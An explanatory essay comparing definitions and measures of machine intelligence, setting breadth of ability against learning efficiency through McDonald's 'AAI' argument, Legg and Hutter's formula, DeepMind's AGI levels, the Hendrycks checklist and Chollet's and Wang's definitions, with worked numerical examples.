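# Adaptation or generality: two ways to define machine intelligence, and what each means for building AI

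## The claim that AI lacks adaptation, not generality

Most AI companies call their goal artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which roughly means a machine that can do the range of mental work people do. The term has no settled definition. *Artificial General Intelligence*, the book that gave the field its name, described general intelligence as not fully well-defined. In September 2026 OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived, or be close, with its new model Astra. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), pointed out that by some older definitions AGI had arrived several years earlier, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Much of this disagreement is over whether intelligence means breadth, which is how many kinds of task a system performs well, or the ability to get better at something unfamiliar by working at it.

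Glenn McDonald, a data engineer known for mapping music genres at Spotify, argued in a short essay, *AAI* (2025), that AI already has generality but lacks adaptation. The middle A stands for "adaptive". McDonald first published the essay on the blog Furia, and Imbue, a company that builds AI tools, then republished it in a version dated May 30, 2025.

### McDonald's argument

McDonald accepts, as many sceptics would not, that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are already general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, agrees in Musser's article. He holds that a model that has learned only to predict the next word of a text can attempt an open-ended set of requests, so AGI arrived with language models. Agüera y Arcas considers the question largely settled, but McDonald concludes that people are working on generality when AI lacks adaptation.

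According to McDonald, AI models cannot change after training, so they cannot learn from the new things they encounter once deployed. More training data will not make up for this, because a record of the past, however detailed, does not show what the future will contain. A useful system therefore has to absorb new data, guidance and associations "on the same foundational level" as what it learned in training, and unlearn its preconceptions as readily as it formed them.

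McDonald compares working with a language model that can't adapt to dealing with an agency that sends a different brilliant polymath every morning. The polymaths share no notes, and each one forgets everything you said if you stop talking to them for five minutes. A junior engineer may also be close to useless on the second day, but at least remembers how to get to the office.

The one worked example is a game of Scrabble. McDonald gave o3, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, a real position from a game with a friend. After nine minutes and 43 seconds, it proposed putting the Q directly left of the E in IDIOT, a word that has no E. Models have changed enormously since, so the anecdote is no guide to what a 2026 system can do. It was also not a very good example of McDonald's own point about adaptation, because the rules of Scrabble do not change, and McDonald grants that a much simpler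 program than o3 could find and score every legal move without learning anything. o3 failed because it could not keep track of a 15-by-15 board. Developers could fix that fault completely in the next model and the model might still not remember its user the next day.

### Where a model keeps what it learns

How much of the argument holds up depends on where a language model stores what it learns. The model is a neural network, a very large calculation that turns the text so far into a guess about what comes next. The calculation uses billions of adjustable numbers called weights (McDonald calls them parameters). During training, a program shows the network a stretch of text, compares its guess with the word that followed, and adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this across a good part of the internet. Further rounds of training teach the model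 to follow instructions and solve problems. After the developer releases the model, the weights normally stay fixed, so what a user explains to the model doesn't change them for that user or anyone else.

McDonald is right about the weights, but a model can also learn from its context. The context is all the text and other input the model can read at one time, including instructions, documents, the conversation so far, and its own earlier output. A model given three invoices coded by a firm's accountant will usually code the fourth in the same way, although its weights have not changed. Researchers call this in-context learning. It lasts only as long as the invoices stay in the context.

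A context can hold only a limited amount of material, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns developers about "context rot", in which the model recalls that material less accurately as the context fills. Anthropic's guidance covers three remedies. Compaction replaces a long context with a shorter summary so that a run can continue, but the model loses whatever the summary left out. Clearing tool results removes bulky output, such as the text of a web page, once the model has used it. Memory keeps notes outside the context until the model needs them. All three are handled by the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, what it keeps and which tools it can use.

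A harness that keeps good notes already meets part of McDonald's complaint. The model may still start each session with no memory of earlier ones, but it can read the notes. The essay's case for its remaining demand, learning at the "same foundational level", is weak. If past data really cannot cover the future, a system needs to learn something after release, but it doesn't follow that the learning has to happen in the weights. McDonald offers no evidence that notes must fail or that changing the weights would work better.

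McDonald gives one reason, that learning at the deepest level is the only way to make steady progress without the cost growing quadratically or worse. The essay has no arithmetic for this, but a simple example shows how the growth could arise. Suppose each day's work adds one page to the folder, and each morning's stranger reads the folder from the start. After 100 days the strangers have read 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 pages between them, while a permanent employee would have read 100. Over *n* days the total is *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which grows with the square of *n*. This example assumes the most naive possible harness. Summaries can shrink the folder, and an index lets the stranger open only the pages that matter that day, but with either one the stranger may miss something important. Experiments have to settle whether that risk is worse than the risks of rewriting a model's weights.

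### Generality, generalisation, adaptation, specialisation

People on both sides of this argument use four similar words interchangeably, though they mean different things. The example of a new employee shows how they differ.

Suppose a small firm hires someone to run its office. On her first morning she can do the accounts, draft a contract, fix a broken spreadsheet and write to a supplier in Spanish. That range is her **generality**. The same morning, she correctly reads an invoice in a layout she has never seen. This is **generalisation**, which means performing well on cases that differ from those seen in training. By the third week she has learned that the landlord answers only text messages and that the director revises drafts twice more after calling them final. Her work improves because she plans around both. This is **adaptation**, which means getting better at a new task or environment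 through experience of it. If the firm then assigns her only payroll work and spends its whole training budget on payroll courses for her, it has chosen **specialisation**.

Generalisation and adaptation are the easiest pair to confuse, because people usually show both at once. Generalisation can show on a first attempt, as it did with the invoice. Adaptation is a change between an earlier attempt and a later one, so a test can't detect it if it allows only one try or wipes the system's memory between tries. Much of the apparent disagreement about how clever AI systems are arises because some people are judging generalisation and others adaptation.

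Skill is different from both generality and adaptation. Musser observes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. The calculator also does not adapt, since it does its thousandth sum no better than its first. McDonald likens a language model to the office manager if she never reached her third week. She has broad abilities and copes well with strange invoices, but she starts each morning with nothing retained from the days before.

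Older writing on AGI did not always separate generality from adaptability. The Kurzweil Library's *Essentials of general intelligence*, an early essay on how to build AGI, treats them as the same thing and places them on a scale from hard-coded responses to the flexible learning of higher animals. Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, still leans that way. Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person has and would learn much better, and that it should not need to take in the whole internet first. Anyone who uses "general" in this sense will find McDonald's slogan close to a contradiction, since a system that cannot adapt would not be general. But that disagreement is about the word, and it does not affect McDonald's factual claim that a system can be competent at a great many things and still not pick up new ones in use.

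### Sorting the definitions: do or learn, and which tasks

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, offers a useful way to compare the competing definitions of a goal for AI. The first question is whether a system must be able to do the tasks out of the box or be able to learn them, much as an employer might hire on a skills test or on a month's trial. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things that humans can do.

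Four of the definitions Goldfeder and colleagues discuss are well known. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined "universal intelligence" in 2007. In 2019, François Chollet defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. OpenAI defined AGI in its charter, and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published another definition in 2025. Two more are useful for comparison. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AGI and superintelligence, defines "full AGI", and Goldfeder and colleagues themselves prefer the goal of Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI).

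| Definition | Do or learn? | Which tasks count? |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Do | Anything computable |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Do | What humans can do |
| OpenAI's charter: autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Do | Important things humans can do |
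| Chollet: efficiency in acquiring new skills | Learn | Roughly what humans can do |
| Full AGI: expert performance at nearly all human intellectual work, with efficient learning | Both | What humans can do |
| SAI: able to adapt until it exceeds humans at any human task, and to useful tasks beyond human reach | Learn | Anything important, human or not |

Some of these placements are open to argument. Goldfeder and colleagues read Legg and Hutter as stressing ability over adaptability. Yet an agent in environments it knows nothing about will succeed mostly by learning, so the definition could reasonably go on the adaptability side. Their verdicts on the rival definitions are less careful than the map. OpenAI's definition appears twice in their table of failed definitions, once under OpenAI's name and once misattributed to Morris and colleagues. They call it inconsistent in one row and impossible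 to assess in the other, though they do say that a definition can fail in several ways and that they list only one.

In-context learning also blurs the line between doing a task and learning it. Suppose a model is given the manual for software that did not exist when its training ended, and ten minutes later it is using the software correctly. Someone who watched from before the model got the manual would say it learned the task, while a customer who saw only the finished work would say it can do the task. Both descriptions apply to a system that learns fast enough, so the "both" in the row for full AGI is more justified than it looks.

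McDonald and Goldfeder's group both emphasize learning over generality, but they start from opposite premises. McDonald thinks AI already has generality. Goldfeder and colleagues think nothing has it, including people, who they argue feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. They disagree mostly because they define the word differently. McDonald uses it to mean handling a wide range of tasks, which is a matter of degree, while Goldfeder's group uses it to mean handling any task at all, which is all or nothing. If generality means the range of tasks a system performs well, both can agree that language models have a lot of it and that this does not settle how well they learn.

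### What depends on the choice

The choice of definition affects what people build and how they test it. Someone who defines intelligence as breadth will test a system on many subjects and score its first answers, while someone who defines it as adaptation will put the system in an unfamiliar environment and measure how quickly it improves. The two tests could rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders, because one system may know more at the start and the other may learn faster.

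The two definitions also affect whether a system should keep learning after release. If being able to do the tasks is enough, a developer can train a model, test it, freeze its weights and release the same model it tested. A system that is meant to keep learning will change after it passes its tests, and two customers who started with identical copies may later have different ones. McDonald welcomes this because he hopes that a system able to adapt to its work will also adapt to the people using it.

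The last choice is whether to build one system or many. Aiming for breadth favours a single large model that does everything. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that aiming for adaptation favours specialists, and see no reason why the AI that predicts protein structures should also do the laundry. It is less clear that adaptation favours specialists. An office manager who can pick up any job in three weeks gives her employer a reason to hire specialists if the firm needs depth, but an equally good reason to hire only her.

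## Measuring generality: performance across many tasks

Measuring breadth requires deciding which tasks to include and how much weight to give each. The best-known proposals differ widely on both, which explains a good part of the disagreement over how general AI has become.

### Every environment a computer could simulate

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter chose the longest list of tasks they could define. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned "the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" into a formula:

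Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. A person pushing buttons qualifies.
- μ is an environment, such as a game. It takes the same history and gives the probability of what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will receive. The agent only ever tries to collect reward, so the environment sets the goal.
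- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which means the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Mathematicians call this Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
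- Σ adds up the results over every such environment that a computer could simulate, and Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give the simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter want agents that prefer simple explanations to do well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor to motivate a definition of intelligence.

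To see what the weights do, suppose only three environments exist. The first rewards the agent for pressing the left button. The second, an example from Legg and Hutter, rewards it for alternating between two buttons. The third is chess. The complexities and rewards below are invented, and a real description of chess would need far more than the 10 bits assumed here.

| | Left button | Alternating buttons | Chess | Υ |
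|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity K, in bits | 3 | 5 | 10 | |
| Weight | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/1,024 | |
| Simple learner | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Learner that remembers its last move | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1375 |
| Chess program | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |

The simple learner gets 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.4 × 1/32 = 0.125. The chess program plays perfectly but scores 1/128 as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have worked well.

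The formula also rewards learning. In Legg and Hutter's version of the alternating game, the reward for a correct move halves every turn, so an agent that needs ten turns to spot the pattern misses nearly all of the available reward. They point out that Υ tests how quickly an agent learns from past data. But an agent built to alternate from its first move would beat one that had to work out the pattern, and the total doesn't indicate whether an agent learned the pattern or was built with it.

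Nobody can compute Υ, both because the list of environments is infinite and because K is itself uncomputable. Suppose a program could compute the complexity of any string. Then a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. This second program would be far shorter than a billion bits, yet it would print a string that, by definition, no program that short can print. So no program can compute K. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they are offering a definition, not a test. A test could approximate Υ by generating environments at random and weighting each by the length of the program that produced it.

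A worse problem is that K depends on the programming language. In a language with chess built in, chess might take 2 bits instead of 10. Its weight would rise to 1/4, and the chess program would score 0.25 and beat both learners. Switching languages provably changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but because K is an exponent in the weight, the 8-bit change here multiplies the weight by 256. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but concede that nobody has found an elegant way to remove the dependence on language.

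### Levels of AGI

More practical measures use tasks that people do rather than all possible environments. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid. Its rows are levels of performance, and its two columns are "narrow", for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "general", for a wide range of non-physical tasks. Level 0 is for things like calculators, which they do not count as AI. They filled in the grid as of September 2023.

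| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
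| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks, no matter how well it does on a few. Morris and colleagues judged the language models of 2023 to be Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, and so rated the models Emerging overall. From Level 2 upward, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a model's written English is compared with that of people fluent in English.

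This measures breadth, but Morris and colleagues include learning in it. They call the ability to learn new skills essential to generality because no developer can prepare a system for every use. McDonald starts from much the same premise but treats learning as separate from generality. Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT as general even though its weights stay fixed, so presumably they thought that what it could learn from its context was enough for the lowest rating.

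The grid is hard to apply. Morris and colleagues offered no benchmark, and they declined to say what share of tasks counts as "most", beyond guessing that it would be very high and probably below 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the link between human percentiles and levels still needs specifying, and that there is no procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks. Generality also comes in degrees, but the grid has only two columns for it. A system that handles tax, contracts and payroll but nothing else would fit awkwardly in either. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the grid for treating generality as an either-or property. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they instead proposed five levels of generality, based on the breadth of the tasks a system has mastered.

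### A checklist of human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) based the list of abilities in *A Definition of AGI* on research in psychology. For more than a century, psychologists have given people large batteries of mental tests and studied which scores rise and fall together. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory groups the results into broad abilities, each containing narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into ten abilities worth 10 points each, so 100% would match a highly proficient, well-educated adult. They then scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

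| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models are now old and their total scores are out of date, but their zeros for long-term memory storage still matter because that category covers most of what McDonald wanted. Its tasks include recalling the name of someone the system met yesterday and formatting a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues called storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck, and said a model without it has a kind of amnesia that forces it to relearn the context in every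 interaction.

The checklist also includes "adaptation", under on-the-spot reasoning. It is worth one point, which GPT-5 did not get. Its example is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number without being told which, hears only "right" or "wrong" after each card, and has to notice when the rule changes. Storage and adaptation together are worth 11 points, so a system could fail all of those tasks and still score 89%.

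Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated this problem. They warned that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for storage would be severely limited, and recommended publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead combines a range of averages, some of which penalize low scores much more than the ordinary average does. It also reports individual averages, including the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so one very low score drags down the result. GPT-5's four working-memory scores, rescaled to 0–100, were 100 for text, 0 for sound, 25 for vision and 50 for combining senses. Their ordinary average is 43.8, while the paper gives a geometric mean of 1.9.

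The true geometric mean of those four scores is zero, because one of the scores is zero. A result of 1.9 requires replacing that zero with a tiny positive number, about 0.0001. Replacing it with 1 would give 18.8. The geometric mean does reveal the gap in GPT-5's abilities, but its exact value here depends mostly on how small a number replaces the zero.

Google DeepMind's follow-up to the levels grid drops the single score. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, including learning and memory. For each faculty, they would measure the percentage of a human sample that a system outperforms, then publish the results as a profile. The sample would represent all adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, which is an easier standard on specialised tasks than the skilled adults used in the 2023 grid. They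 have not yet scored any real system, and they report large gaps in the existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and social cognition.

The two checklists differ on whether to count the harness, the software around the model. Suppose a harness saves notes from Monday's conversation and the model reads them on Tuesday. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of workaround a "capability contortion", in which a strength covers for a weakness and creates a brittle illusion of generality. Their examples are using very long contexts instead of stored memory and search tools instead of reliable recall. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that the same model then seems to become more intelligent when someone improves its software, as if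 a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

For an employer, Burnell's rule seems better. If the notes work, the balance sheet comes out in the right format, and it hardly matters where the format was stored. But Hendrycks and colleagues have a point about durability. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation and stop working when a task builds up days or weeks of material. A test that lasted for weeks would detect that failure, and its designers wouldn't have to decide which kinds of memory are genuine.

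### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose dropping intelligence from evaluation. Psychologists and neuroscientists do not agree on what it is, and Dhar and colleagues find that scores on supposed intelligence tests such as ARC poorly predict which models people prefer or which do well at practical tasks. Of three assumptions behind such tests, they keep only generality, the assumption that a system should do well across many tasks. They reject stability, the assumption that some fixed set of tasks can represent all tasks, and realism, the assumption that a hidden property called intelligence explains the scores.

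They define generality as expected performance. Let Q be a probability distribution over tasks, giving the chance that each task comes up, and let *f*(*t*) be the model's score on task *t*, from 0 to 1. The model's generality is the average of *f*(*t*) over tasks drawn from Q. If half the tasks are translation, on which a model scores 0.9, and half are bookkeeping, on which it scores 0.5, its generality is 0.7.

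Written this way, the formula covers most of the measures above. Universal intelligence is, up to a constant factor, expected performance under a Q that favours simple environments. The Hendrycks total is expected performance under a Q that gives ten human abilities equal weight. People disagree about what Q should be, and the definition leaves that open. Dhar and colleagues say an evaluator needs only a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but the evaluator still has to choose which distribution of tasks the sample should represent.

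Their thought experiment has the same gap. An engineer who believes in stability trains a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. An engineer who believes in generality trains a robot for all three sports, and it copes with all three, but it can play polo because its engineer included polo in the training. The example gives no reason to think that either robot could manage a sport outside its training, such as water polo. The main advantage of Dhar and colleagues' approach over a fixed benchmark is that evaluators could change the task list as people's uses change.

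They also see that an average can mislead. Two models might have the same average although one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore arrange the tasks by difficulty, *h*, and plot the model's average success at each difficulty, which they write ψ(*h*). To summarise the curve in one number they measure its spread, *S*, and define generality a second time as Γ = 1/*S*:

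*S*² = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)² ψ(*h*) d*h*

Here *h̄* is the average difficulty of the tasks the model solves. A small spread is supposed to mean that the model succeeds on easy tasks and its success rate then declines cleanly as difficulty rises, which Dhar and colleagues call general behaviour. A large spread is supposed to mean scattered or specialised success. They credit the idea to earlier work by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues.

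The printed formula does not do this. If a model solves everything up to difficulty *H* and nothing beyond, then ψ is 1 from 0 to *H*, *h̄* is *H*/2, and the integral is *H*³/12. For *H* = 2, *S* is 0.82 and Γ is 1.22. For *H* = 10, *S* is 9.13 and Γ is 0.11. The second model solves everything the first does and much more, but its generality score Γ is about one-eleventh as high.

| What the model solves | Γ |
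|---|---|
| Everything from difficulty 0 to 2 | 1.22 |
| Everything from 0 to 10 | 0.11 |
| Only difficulty 0 to 1 | 3.46 |
| Only difficulty 9 to 10 | 3.46 |
| Everything from 0 to 9 | 0.13 |
| Everything from 1 to 10 | 0.13 |

Using Γ only to compare models of equal ability, meaning those with the same area under the curve, solves the problem in some cases but not others. A model that solves half the tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 4 has the same area as one that solves all of them from 0 to 2. Γ is 0.61 for the first and 1.22 for the second, which correctly identifies the cleaner decline. But the models in the last two rows of the table also have equal areas. On a scale that stops at 10, one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other only on the easiest. Dhar and colleagues used this pair to show why averages are inadequate, but Γ is also the same for both, because a curve and its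 mirror image have the same spread.

These problems don't affect the curve itself. Like the Hendrycks checklist, it is more useful before it is reduced to a single number, because anyone comparing the two plots can see where each model failed.

### Is AI already general?

If generality is only breadth, there is a good case that AI has had it for years. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig made this case in 2023. As Morris and colleagues summarise their argument, generality is the key property of AGI, and the models had enough of it because they could discuss many topics, carry out many tasks, work in several languages, handle more than text, and learn from a few examples or none. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks also argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI is already general.

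Morris and colleagues replied that generality requires performance as well as breadth. In their view, a model that can write code and do mathematics, but not reliably, is not yet general enough. Their complaint about unreliable mathematics was aimed at the models of 2023 and fits newer ones less well. The general point still holds, because a model has to meet some minimum standard on a task before it counts as able to do it. Where to set that standard is another choice, and people who set it differently can disagree about whether the same model is general.

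In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that any single scale could measure general intelligence. They accept something close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition, on which general intelligence is a matter of degree. But they see no non-arbitrary way to weight the many possible goals and environments, so two models of intelligence that are about equally plausible will give the same system very different scores. They also expect AI to have what they call strange intelligence, which combines superhuman ability in some areas with errors that few people would make. On this view, neither a silly mistake nor a high IQ score shows whether a system has general intelligence.

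This is also a problem for Dhar and colleagues' curve. They order tasks by the resources needed to solve them, but a machine may fail at a task that takes a person almost no effort and easily solve tasks that people find much harder. If the difficulty scale is based on people, an AI's curve may not decline smoothly.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about the numbers, but not every comparison is arbitrary. GPT-5's overall score of 57% depends on the weights given to Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities. However, GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten, so it will come out level or ahead under any set of weights with no negative values.

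When each system is better at different tasks, the weights can change which one ranks higher. Suppose two models both average 75 on an index that gives mathematics and report-writing equal weight. The first scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in reports, and the second scores 60 in mathematics and 90 in reports. For an employer whose work is four-fifths reports and one-fifth mathematics, the second model averages 84 and the first only 66. For an employer with the opposite mix of work, the first model leads by the same 18 points. Their equal index scores would not help either employer choose between them.

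## Measuring adaptation: how efficiently a system learns

An employer who knows what mix of work it needs done can choose between finished systems by their scores. Scores are less useful for predicting how a system will handle work it wasn't prepared for, because two systems can reach the same score in different ways. One may have worked out the tasks from a few examples, while developers may have programmed the answers into the other or trained it on millions of nearly identical cases. Definitions of intelligence based on adaptation are meant to distinguish between these systems.

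### How developers can buy skill

Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence, because developers can raise that skill as much as they like by adding priors or training data. Priors are whatever the system knows before it starts learning the task, such as the chess knowledge that Deep Blue's engineers built in by hand.

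Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table for a video game that can supply unlimited practice. The table stores a very large sample of situations, each with a good move. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and makes the same move. With enough entries it could master any video game, but no amount of data would let it handle situations unlike those it has stored. Chollet thought the game-playing systems of the time were not much better. OpenAI Five beat top players at Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

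People find this argument surprising because skill is good evidence of intelligence in humans. A strong human chess player must have learned the game, with abilities that they could have used to learn something else. A chess program may have no such abilities. Chollet attributes the intelligence to the engineers who wrote the program, and considers the program itself no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write out a proof.

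By the same reasoning, a new problem must be new to the developer as well as the system, because a developer who has already solved it may have built in the solution. In the 1960s the program ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests, but its author had seen such puzzles and worked out how to solve them. Chollet therefore wants tests that neither the system nor its developers have met before, which would measure what he calls developer-aware generalisation. He does not object to measuring skill when people only want a system to do the task exactly as specified.

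### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, allowing for what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. His formula separates the learner from the "skill program" it produces, which is a frozen procedure for doing a particular task. In training, the learner meets situations from the task, gets feedback and produces the program. The evaluation then runs the program on new situations, without the learner. For a neural network that plays a game, the learner is the training algorithm and the skill program is the trained network.

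*I* = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ Pr(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value of reaching it. Whoever does the measuring chooses both.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training, and Pr(C) is its probability. Σ adds up only the curricula that bring the system to level θ, so a system that gets there half the time earns about half the credit.
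- GD is the generalisation difficulty, P is the system's priors and E is its experience.
- The average runs over a set of tasks that Chollet calls the scope.

The last three quantities, GD, P and E, are all fractions of the length of the shortest program that does the task at level θ. That length is again a Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose the program is 100 bits long.

P is the share of the solution that the system has at the start. If the solution takes 100 bits to write from scratch but only 80 with the untrained system to work from, P is 0.2. Irrelevant knowledge barely changes P, so the measured efficiency of a system learning tax law falls very little if it also knows the kings of France.

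E measures the relevant information that the system receives in training. At each step, E counts the bits of information about the solution that are in the new data and that the system doesn't already have. Noise and repetition of what the system already knows add nothing. But if the system fails to absorb something and sees it again, those bits count again.

GD compares the solution with the simplest program that would have performed perfectly in training. It is the share of the solution still missing when someone has both that program and the untrained system to work from. (Chollet's prose calls it the share that these explain, but the formula gives the share they leave unexplained, and only the formula fits his statement that a task has zero difficulty when the simplest training program is good enough.)

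Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. The point at −0.75 is labelled "false" and the point at 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits both is "true if above zero". The next point, at −0.1, is true, so the rule fails. A program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right, because −0.1 is 0.25 from the true point and 0.65 from the false one. That program is longer, and the extra length would have seemed unnecessary during training.

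The invented figures below show how the parts combine. All three systems reach the required level every time, and ω and θ both equal 1.

| | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Slow learner, which needs to see everything twice | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Well-prepared system | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The well-prepared system starts with 90 of the 100 bits, so at most 10 can be missing and its GD can't exceed 0.1. It needs the least training of the three but scores only a quarter as high as the quick learner. A system that started with the whole solution would score zero.

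P + E is the same for the quick learner and the well-prepared system. The same is true of any two systems that end up with the whole shortest solution and receive each part they lacked exactly once. Between such systems, the formula discounts prior knowledge only through GD. The denominator mostly penalises slow learners, although a system that reaches the required level with a different program may need less than the full 100 bits.

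### What the formula leaves out

Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure exactly, for the same reason they can't calculate universal intelligence. Chollet offers it as a guide to research and says that other definitions may be equally valid. To compare systems in practice, he recommends choosing ones with similar priors, giving them the same tasks, setting a skill level they can all reach, and seeing which needs the least experience to reach it. The same paper introduced the first ARC test, which he designed on these principles.

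The formula also doesn't cleanly separate prior knowledge from the ability to learn. Chollet says that knowing how to learn should not count against a system, because that is what the test is meant to measure. But P depends on the whole untrained system, including its learning procedure. If a good general learning strategy makes the solution shorter to write down, it raises P just as a stored answer would. Chollet concedes in a footnote that the line between knowing things and knowing how to learn is subjective.

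The basic version of the formula also resets the learner before every new task, so McDonald's forgetful polymaths could score very well if they learned each day's job quickly, even if they forgot it by evening. Chollet says the formula could be extended to learning over a lifetime.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, makes a broader objection. It accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that this is all people mean by the word. The table above gives the doubt some support. An accountant who masters a new tax form in an hour is like the well-prepared system, because she has most of the solution before she begins. A beginner who took all week over the same form could outscore her. That result is reasonable for comparing their ability to learn, but few people would conclude that the accountant's training had made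 her less intelligent.

### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Chollet's formula counts information and leaves out time, computation, energy and risk, though he says others could add them. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, makes scarcity part of the definition. It defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings when it has "insufficient knowledge and resources" for the problems it meets.

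Wang means three things by "insufficient". The system is finite, so it has to ration its memory and processing. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a correct answer may be worthless if it comes late. It is also open, so there is no restriction on what the tasks can be about. An office manager meets all three conditions when the landlord rings during the payroll run with a problem she has never seen and wants an answer by noon. Wang distinguishes this from merely having limited resources, because a system with limited resources could accept only the tasks it knows it can finish, which his definition rules out.

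For Wang, a system adapts when it adjusts its behaviour based on its experience, even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. Chollet, by contrast, counts only training that reaches the required level. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) notes that the two may mean different things by "adapt", and prefers Wang's meaning.

A published reply to Wang, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would be closer to how people talk about animals and human experts. This seems right, at least for measurement, because an outside tester who ignored results would struggle to tell a system that adapts but has bad luck from one that changes its behaviour at random.

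Wang treats fixed ability, such as instinct in an animal or ordinary computation in a machine, as the opposite of intelligence. Wang accepts that a fixed system is usually simpler and more efficient when the environment hardly changes, and that neither a fixed nor an adaptive system works when the environment changes completely unpredictably. Adaptation is useful between these extremes, when the environment changes slowly enough for experience to remain relevant.

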